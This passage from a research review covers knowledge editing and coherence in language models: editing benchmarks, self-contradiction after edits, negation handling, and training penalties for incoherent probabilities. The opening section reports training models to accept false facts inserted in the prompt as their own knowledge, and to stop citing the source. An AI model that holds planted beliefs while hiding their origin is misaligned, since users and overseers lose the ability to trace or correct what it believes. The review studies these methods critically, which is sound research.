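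Sutradhar and Roger's belief rate is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt. An answer that includes "according to the facts provided" may use the information correctly, but they count it as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Part of the increase comes from the model no longer naming its source. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that acted on the new fact rose from 0.30 to 0.57, and the share that also didn't cite the prompt rose from 0.08 to 0.32.

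On questions about causes and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to models that had learned each fact from documents. It held to the facts less firmly when a question assumed the opposite of a fact or when a user twice said that reliable sources disagreed. Reading its middle layers while it answered revealed few words such as "false" or "wrong", about as few as in a model trained on documents about that particular fact, and far fewer than in the original model when it processed the same false facts.

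Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the source. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and scores were lower on facts from two public datasets.

This method differs from editing in that the model permanently learns to accept tagged facts, but each fact lasts only while it stays in the prompt. That can be an advantage. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on documents about a single false fact lose much of their ability to tell real people and places from fictional ones, whereas their own model kept most of it.

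### Models that state the new fact and then deny it

In longer answers, an edited model can state the new fact, then correct itself and return to the old one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often this happened with direct questions and with questions that mentioned both the old and the new answer. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself on at least one of the two question types in about 30 per cent of cases after editing with AlphaEdit, and in 47 per cent with a fine-tuning method called AdaLoRA.

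One experiment tested whether damage from editing was responsible by forcing an unedited Qwen2.5-7B to begin its answer with the new fact. The model then denied the fact in 95.6 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 6.6 per cent when the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as an agreement to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that any method that overwrites isolated facts inevitably produces contradictions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the unedited model had no reason to abandon the old fact, so it was coherent for it to correct a false statement. Edited models contradicted themselves far less often, which suggests that the edits had changed more than the opening words.

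A method called CODE trains a model to answer without an explanation in its prompt the way a copy of the model answers with one. In one group of edits, Llama and Qwen models trained this way each contradicted themselves about the new fact in about 6 per cent of cases. The same training without explanations gave 23 per cent for Llama and 54 per cent for Qwen. The explanations therefore seem to reduce contradictions, though CODE has so far been shown to work only on models with up to 8 billion weights.

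### Consequences of an edit

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used a program to find rules in a database of facts and turned the rules into test questions. For example, if an edit changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the rule that spouses share a citizenship implies that her husband is now Australian too. They report scores up to 24 per cent lower on implied facts than on edited facts.

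This is weak evidence about coherence. Married people can have different citizenships, so changing only Hobson's creates no contradiction. The main models were versions of GPT-2, which also did badly on the edited facts themselves. With the editing method ROME, they scored at most 16 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer.

Ye and colleagues obtained much better results by asking questions in an ordinary chat and letting the model write a full answer. The questions combined the edited fact with another one the model already knew. A judge model rated how well the answers agreed with the edited fact, from 0 to 100. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6 before editing with ROME and 66 after. After editing, about 57 per cent of its answers got full marks and 24 per cent got zero. In most of the correct answers, the model first stated the edited fact and then used it for the next step.

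Other tests of the same editing method were less encouraging. After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52 in Ye and colleagues' experiment but answered only 10 per cent of two-step questions correctly in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment. These results aren't directly comparable, because the questions were different and Ye and colleagues gave partial credit. In both studies, a single edit didn't reliably carry over to the consequences of the new fact.

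Writing out the steps could also help with negation. A model that first recalls "her mother language is English" could then reject "her mother language is not English". Liu and colleagues required an immediate completion or a one-word verdict, so their tests don't show whether this would work.

### Which updates reach related sentences, and how to test them

Training on many varied documents has worked best so far at making a new fact carry over to related sentences, provided the fact is plausible. Training with an explanation of the change also looks promising. A short locate-then-edit update reliably changes the completion, and a capable model can sometimes reason from the new fact, but its responses to the negation and to true/false questions often don't change to match. A fact in the prompt can guide many answers while it is there, but the model drops it more easily when someone disputes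 it. None of these studies measured the negation gap before and after an update, so even the best method hasn't been directly tested for coherence.

The usual benchmarks would miss many of these failures. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the three original measures, which test whether the model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and keeps its answers to unrelated questions. A model that writes "English" whenever "Darrieux" appears can pass all three. A check in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tests the same relation with another subject, such as where a different person works. It would not detect this shortcut either, because the shortcut depends on the original subject's name.

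A better benchmark would include the following:

1. The same questions for the unedited model, including the negated ones.
2. Probabilities for the new claim, the old claim and the negation of each. If the new answer excludes the old one, the new claim and "not French" should rise while the old claim and "not English" fall. The negation gap alone isn't enough, since it can stay at zero when nothing changes.
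3. True/false questions about every edited fact, along with facts the model already knew, to show how often it accepts statements in general.
4. Questions about other properties of the same subject, such as Darrieux's place of birth.
5. Consequences that really follow from the edit, with and without room to reason.
6. Results after one edit as well as after thousands.
7. Complete answers, so that a later denial counts.

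The last of these needs a judge that interprets negation correctly. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* counts an edit as successful only if the first 50 tokens contain the new answer and never the old one. This catches a model that returns to "French", but it would also fail the coherent answer "English, not French". *EtCon* (2025) instead gives the question, the target and the whole answer to a stronger model, which decides whether the answer is correct. This can work for such answers, as long as researchers first check that the judge handles "not" correctly.

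## Methods for making a model's beliefs more coherent

The simplest way to make a model's answers coherent is to correct them after the model gives them. Other methods calculate the probability of a negated claim outside the network, or change the training so that incoherent answers become less likely. A small negation gap doesn't prove that a method works, because vague or overconfident answers can also produce one. A useful method should also keep the answers accurate and work on facts and connectives not used in training.

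### Changing the fewest answers

Two early systems, BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) and ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022), make a model's yes/no answers more consistent. BeliefBank stores the answers and checks them against rules that people supplied. ConCoRD uses a second model to detect which answers conflict. Both then search for the set of changes that removes the conflicts with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for changing an answer is larger if the model was more confident in it.

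Suppose the rules are that every bird is an animal and that no bird is a fish, and a model answers three questions about penguins.

| Claim | Probability | Model's answer | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penguin is a bird | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| A penguin is an animal | 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| A penguin is a fish | 0.2 | no | no | no |

Either repair changes only one answer. The first is cheaper because the model was nearly undecided about "animal" but confident about "bird".

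The same procedure can make a model's answers less accurate. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a whale is a fish" and 0.4 to "a whale has gills". Since fish have gills, the smallest change that makes the answers consistent is to mark the second statement as true, which adds another wrong answer. The procedure also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any question outside the stored collection still gets the old answer.

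### Moving probabilities to the nearest coherent set

Projection makes a model's probabilities coherent, as these systems do with yes/no answers. It replaces them with the nearest coherent probabilities, which the linear program for the arbitrage profit can also find. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tried this on a small untrained Qwen model, using 206 pairs of questions about real facts. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent for claims and their negations, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent for pairs that asked about the same claim in two ways.

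When a model accepts both a claim and its negation, exactly one of the two answers is right. If it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, projection changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, so the model then accepts only the answer it was more confident in. This raises accuracy if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. On the reworded questions, the model was no better than guessing before its two answers were averaged, so those answers contained little knowledge to combine. The fall of about three points could also be due to chance, because there were so few pairs.

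Dragonevskiy shows that projection still reduces the total squared error when it enforces only some of the rules, which makes it practical for large collections of claims. Some of the coherence comes from making the probabilities less confident. For example, if a model assigns 0.9 to both a claim and its negation, projection changes both to 0.5. This is reasonable because the original answers gave no indication of which was true.

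### Computing "not" outside the network

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that models contradict themselves because they treat "not" like any other token. In their proof, a model divides a total probability of 1 among all possible strings of a given length. If any string other than "A" and "not A" has some probability, those two add up to less than 1, but the complement rule requires exactly 1. Logical truths cause a similar problem, because there are many of them and each should have probability 1.

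Asher and Bhar's second proof starts from the fact that each step added to a chain of reasoning lowers the probability of the whole chain. They conclude that an unrelated sentence must eventually become more probable than the correct next step. On this view, a long enough chain is certain to contain an error.

Asher and Bhar propose using the model only for sentences without "not" and letting a program compute p(not A) = 1 − p(A). To complete a negated sentence, the program takes the model's five most likely completions of the positive sentence and reverses their order. They illustrate the calculation with three cities.

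| City | "The capital of France is …" | "The capital of France is not …" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Toulouse | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Marseille | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The numbers in the last column are degrees of belief in three separate claims, which could all be true of some city that isn't the capital. They add up to 2, so they can't be next-word probabilities.

Asher and Bhar tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words. The table shows how often each model gave the same completion with and without "not" on 2,926 prompts.

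| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on questions and answers | "Not" computed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1,038 | 743 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 970 | 814 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the method, because reversing the order puts the original answer last. The quality of the completions is a better test. The method produced 6 meaningless completions for RoBERTa and 162 for BERT.

A harder task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another when either contains a negation. Rules based on the same idea raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 71 to 80 per cent on one dataset and from 43 to 72 per cent on another. Accuracy rose to 94 and 96 per cent when the rules were given correct labels for the sentences without negation, so most of the remaining errors came from Llama's judgements of those sentences.

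Applying the rules also requires knowing which words "not" applies to. In "a man with blue shoes was not sleeping", it applies to the sleeping but not the shoes. Asher and Bhar marked this in the data themselves. On the first dataset, ignoring this information reduced the score with correct labels from 94 to 85 per cent.

This method makes the negation gap zero without making the probabilities vague, because it computes p(not A) as 1 − p(A) instead of asking the model about "not A". But if the model is biased towards "yes", the error in p(A) carries over to p(not A). The method also doesn't change how the model handles "not" when it writes freely. For "and", Asher and Bhar multiply the model's p(A) by its p(B given A). The probabilities are still incoherent if p(B) times p(A given B) gives a different product. Asher and Bhar's experiments don't test "and" or "or" in this way.

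### Does the proof cover models that reason in text?

The proof concerns the probability that a model writes a particular sentence, not its degree of belief that the sentence is true. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 when asked about A and 0.3 when asked about "not A". Its degrees of belief, measured by its yes/no answers, are coherent, even though it may be very unlikely to write either sentence. In Asher and Bhar's own experiments, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa answered simple yes/no questions about negated statements perfectly after fine-tuning. They attribute this to the models having only two possible answers to choose from.

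The same distinction undermines the argument about long chains. If every step of an argument has ten equally good wordings, each with probability 0.1, any particular ten-step text has a probability of one in ten billion, even though the model never makes a mistake. Errors do accumulate if each step has some chance of being wrong and the model doesn't correct itself, but that assumption about reliability doesn't follow from how the model assigns probabilities to text.

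A model that reasons before writing a number is even further from the proof's assumptions, because it can write 0.7 for a claim in one reply and 0.3 for its negation in another. Potash checked whether seven such models gave probabilities that added up to 1 when they should, including for a claim and its negation. Each question went in a separate request. The median error was at most 0.02 for every model and 0.003 or less for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. These results show that treating "not" as a token doesn't make contradiction inevitable. The same models were less coherent on problems harder than these simple sums, so reasoning in text doesn't guarantee coherence.

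In Asher and Bhar's example of faulty reasoning, Llama 2 7B answered two preliminary questions correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from the answers. About 12 per cent of its chains of reasoning contained errors that the method could correct. Correcting them didn't raise the score, because the preliminary answers were often wrong too.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

Training can change the beliefs themselves. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, first asked why a model might be inconsistent even if every author in its training text is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three items as follows:

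- The first author ranks them a, b, c.
- The second ranks them b, c, a.
- The third ranks them c, a, b.

Two of the three authors put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that sides with the majority on each sentence will believe all three sentences, which can't all be true. But this problem affects only yes/no beliefs. A model that gives each sentence a probability of two thirds is coherent, because those probabilities follow from giving each author's ranking a probability of one third. Contradictory authors alone therefore don't explain why a model's probabilities break the axioms of probability.

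In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained 60 models from scratch on artificial text. Each corpus contained 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors, who partly agreed about how to rank 200 items. Each sentence was two items joined by a symbol meaning "before" or "after". A model's degree of belief in a sentence was the probability it gave to that sentence's symbol when the symbol was left blank.

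They then trained each model further on text it had written itself, in 300 rounds. In every round, the procedure was as follows:

1. Prompt the model with sentences it strongly believes, and let it continue.
2. Keep well-formed sentences from the continuations to which the model gives the highest scores.
3. Hide the symbol in each sentence and train the model to restore it, mixing in some sentences from the original corpus.

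The continuations are supposed to state consequences of what the model already believes, so training on them should make its other beliefs consistent with those.

Self-training made the models more coherent on several measures. One was whether p(A given B) × p(B) equals p(B given A) × p(A), since both should be the probability of "A and B". Another was whether the order of two sentences in the prompt affected the answer. The models also violated a transitivity rule less often, but this is weaker evidence because even coherent probabilities can violate the rule. It requires the probability that a comes before c to be at least p(a before b) × p(b before c). For the three authors above, that probability is 1/3 and the product is 4/9.

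Self-training had no effect on negation because the models already satisfied the complement rule. Satisfying it is weak evidence of coherence, since "before" and "after" are options for the same blank and their probabilities add up to 1 unless the model gives some probability to another symbol. A better test would compare "a before b" with "b before a", which are separate questions. Self-training also did little to make the models accept a conclusion when the prompt contained its premises, especially a conclusion they had strongly disbelieved.

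Vagueness probably doesn't explain the gains. In the 2022 experiments, the models' beliefs became much less definite at the start of self-training, then gradually more definite again. It is harder to tell whether accuracy rose, because the authors disagreed about much of the ranking and many sentences had no agreed answer. The language also has no words for "and" or "or", so the experiments don't show whether self-training improves how models use those words.

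Betz and Richardson also taught the models a fact that contradicted something all the authors believed. When self-training continued, the models accepted the fact and adjusted related beliefs without losing much coherence. Training only on the new sentence made their beliefs much less coherent. Adding a fixed sample of their old beliefs to the training data didn't help, and left them with almost no definite beliefs. This supports the suggestion from the editing experiments that a model needs training on a new fact's consequences as well as on the fact itself.

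### Penalising broken rules

Another approach adds the rules of logic to the training loss. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fine-tune models on a limited set of facts and rules with a "neuro-symbolic" loss, so called because it combines a neural network with symbolic logic. The standard loss of this type is the semantic loss:

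loss = −ln Σ_z Π_i P(z_i).

Here z runs over the rows of the truth table in which the rule holds, and P(z_i) is p_i if claim i is true in that row and 1 − p_i if it is false. The sum is the probability that the rule would hold if the claims were independent. For the rule that exactly one of A and "not A" is true, the loss is

−ln[p(A) × (1 − p(not A)) + (1 − p(A)) × p(not A)].

The table compares it with the arbitrage profit, which other researchers propose to use as a penalty.

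| p(A) | p(not A) | Semantic loss | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The semantic loss is lower when a model gives a statement and its negation the incoherent probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 than when it gives them the coherent probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Because the loss rewards certainty, it can't make a model coherent by making it less certain, but it can make the model overconfident. This does little harm when the training facts are known, since their probabilities should be close to 0 or 1. The loss would be a poor way to train a forecaster, who should often give probabilities in between.

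Calanzone and colleagues report that their method made models more consistent on a given rule than earlier methods did, and that one model could learn several rules at once. The gains also extended to similar facts from datasets not used for training. This is better evidence than consistency on the training facts alone, but it doesn't show that the method would help with very different subjects or rules. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found in fact-checking experiments that ordinary fine-tuning made answers more consistent.

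### Training against a bettor

Andrews proposes adding arbitrage profit, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, to the training loss. A developer would generate sets of linked claims, ask the model for their probabilities and penalise it in proportion to this profit. The developer wouldn't need to know which claims are true. A second model could look for the questions that expose the most incoherence, and including several wordings of each claim would also penalise the model for giving them different probabilities. Andrews doesn't test the proposal.

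Dragonevskiy did test such a penalty, and gives a reason why ordinary training might need one. Suppose one author asserts a claim and another denies it, and 80 per cent of formal texts come from the first author while 80 per cent of informal texts come from the second. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after an informal one. The training loss never compares the two prompts, so more data of the same kind won't remove the difference. But a user who only wants to know whether the claim is true should get the same probability from both prompts.

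The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. All versions trained on facts with known answers, and some also had a penalty for two kinds of incoherence: giving a claim and its negation probabilities that didn't add up to 1, and answering the same question differently in Russian and English. The penalty almost eliminated the first kind, but two of the four runs lost much of their accuracy. The models had avoided the penalty by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent but unrelated to the truth.

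A second experiment used a weaker penalty and added a squared-error term, which is the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth for claims with known answers. The table compares the results on facts that were not in the training data. The version without the squared-error term comes from the first experiment.

| | Before training | Facts only | With penalty | With penalty and squared error |
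|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median negation gap | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

Training on facts alone raised accuracy but widened the negation gap. With the penalty and the squared-error term, the gap almost disappeared and accuracy was about the same as with facts alone, though one of the ten runs still went clearly wrong.

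Some of the improvement came from the squared-error term, not the penalty. That term also covers negations, so it teaches the model that the negation of a true claim is false, and on its own it reduced the gap to 0.24. It did not reduce the differences between the Russian and English questions, which the penalty cut by about two thirds.

The improvement extended to a new wording of "not". Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5-mini with "it is not the case that" and tested it with "it is false that". The model's median negation gap was about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the version without the penalty. The improvement did not clearly extend to "and". In the first experiment, the average arbitrage profit on conjunctions was 0.070 before training, 0.069 after training with the penalty, and 0.118 after training on facts alone. The penalty may therefore have prevented some damage without teaching the model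 anything new about conjunctions. None of the experiments tested "or".

Results were less stable with a model of 7 billion weights. One of four runs fell to near-chance accuracy on facts, though four more runs with different settings avoided this. Dragonevskiy also found that this model was nearly certain of most of its answers before this training, and near-certainty alone can make the negation gap small. The results for the trained models include accuracy but no Brier scores, so they don't show whether the models remained suitably uncertain about claims they couldn't reliably classify as true or false.

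Training for accuracy may improve coherence even without a penalty for incoherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced arbitrage violations, although the training didn't target them. This differs from Dragonevskiy's result, where training on facts alone increased the negation gap. The results may differ because the forecasting training rewarded good probabilities, whereas the fact training rewarded only the correct "yes" or "no". Confirming this would require comparing the two kinds of training on the same model.

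### The Scientist AI objective

LawZero, a safety research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to build coherence into an entire AI system. Its Scientist AI has no goals and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. As Potash describes it, the Predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give, and the Explainer generates possible explanations of the evidence. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can estimate how likely each explanation is and average its answers over the explanations.

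The two routes should give the same answer by the law of total probability, which Potash's newspaper problems also tested. The training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among the explanations. Its only minimum is the ideal Bayesian answer, for which the two routes always agree.

In theory, this rules out the easy solutions that Dragonevskiy's models found, because neither answering 0.5 to everything nor being consistently wrong is the ideal Bayesian answer. But training may stop short of the minimum, and the designers expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent", which is partly why they introduced averaging. Potash's experiment doesn't test the objective, because none of the seven models had been trained on it, but averaging did not reliably make their answers more accurate. Testing the proposal would require training a Predictor and comparing its direct and averaged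 answers with the truth, including on compound claims unlike those in its training data.
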